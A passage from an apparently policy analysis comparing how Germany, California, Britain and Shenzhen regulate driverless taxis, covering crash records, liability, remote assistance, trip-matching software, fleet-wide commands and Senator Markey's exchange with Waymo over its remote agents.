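| Records | Sensor data from 30 seconds before a collision, plus regular reports | Approvals, outside commands and connection quality, among others | Not yet set | Data from 90 seconds before a crash or failure (guidance) |
| Who pays for injuries | Courts decide; company must have funds | Keeper, regardless of fault | Insurer first | Owner or manager, in Shenzhen |

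Germany has the clearest binding rules on remote assistance, and California has the most detailed reporting to a regulator. Neither requires a company to publish its help rate. A legislator could combine the two approaches by requiring the same records as Germany and having a regulator publish yearly totals from them, without adopting Germany's requirement for engineers.

### Trip matching and commands to the fleet

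None of the four systems has detailed rules for how software matches riders with driverless cars. California's January draft comes close by counting "dispatching" as remote operations support, along with assistance, remote driving and customer support. But the definition covers only work done by a person, so it excludes software that assigns trips. The training and licensing rules apply only to remote drivers and assistants.

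California does restrict the matching software indirectly. Companies must certify that their cars cannot drive autonomously outside the ODD they have declared, so a car should be unable to complete a trip beyond it even if the software approves the trip. Companies must also have a process for updating maps as roads change. The state's passenger-service regulator decides some questions about who may ride, such as whether a child can travel alone.

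California's rules for heavy trucks go further. A remote assistant or driver who chooses a detour may not rely only on a commercial mapping program that ignores the truck's size. An alternative route is allowed only when the truck has to keep moving for safety, not for a commercial reason. This puts safety ahead of delivery times in a decision that a dispatcher might otherwise make. California has no equivalent rule for a taxi company deciding whether to send more cars into a crowded area.

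Commands sent to a whole fleet are also lightly regulated. California officials can send one through an area-clearance order, but the state's rules for remote staff set no general limit on what a company employee may order every car to do. Germany's requirement to store outside commands could help an investigator trace a bad one to its sender. Once Britain's licensing system is running, the operator would have to respond to any problem such a command caused.

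Markey's questions also focused on the people who assist individual cars. In his letter, he compared them with aircraft dispatchers. McNamara objected that dispatchers monitor flights, plan routes around weather and oversee mechanical condition, while Waymo's agents only answer requests. McNamara was right about the agents, but Waymo does similar work elsewhere in the company when it keeps its cars off roads that may flood or decides whether to suspend service before a storm. An airline dispatcher in the United States needs a federal certificate and shares responsibility with the captain for the safety of the flight, but California's rules require no comparable certificate for the person who decides whether hundreds of driverless taxis should stay out in a storm.
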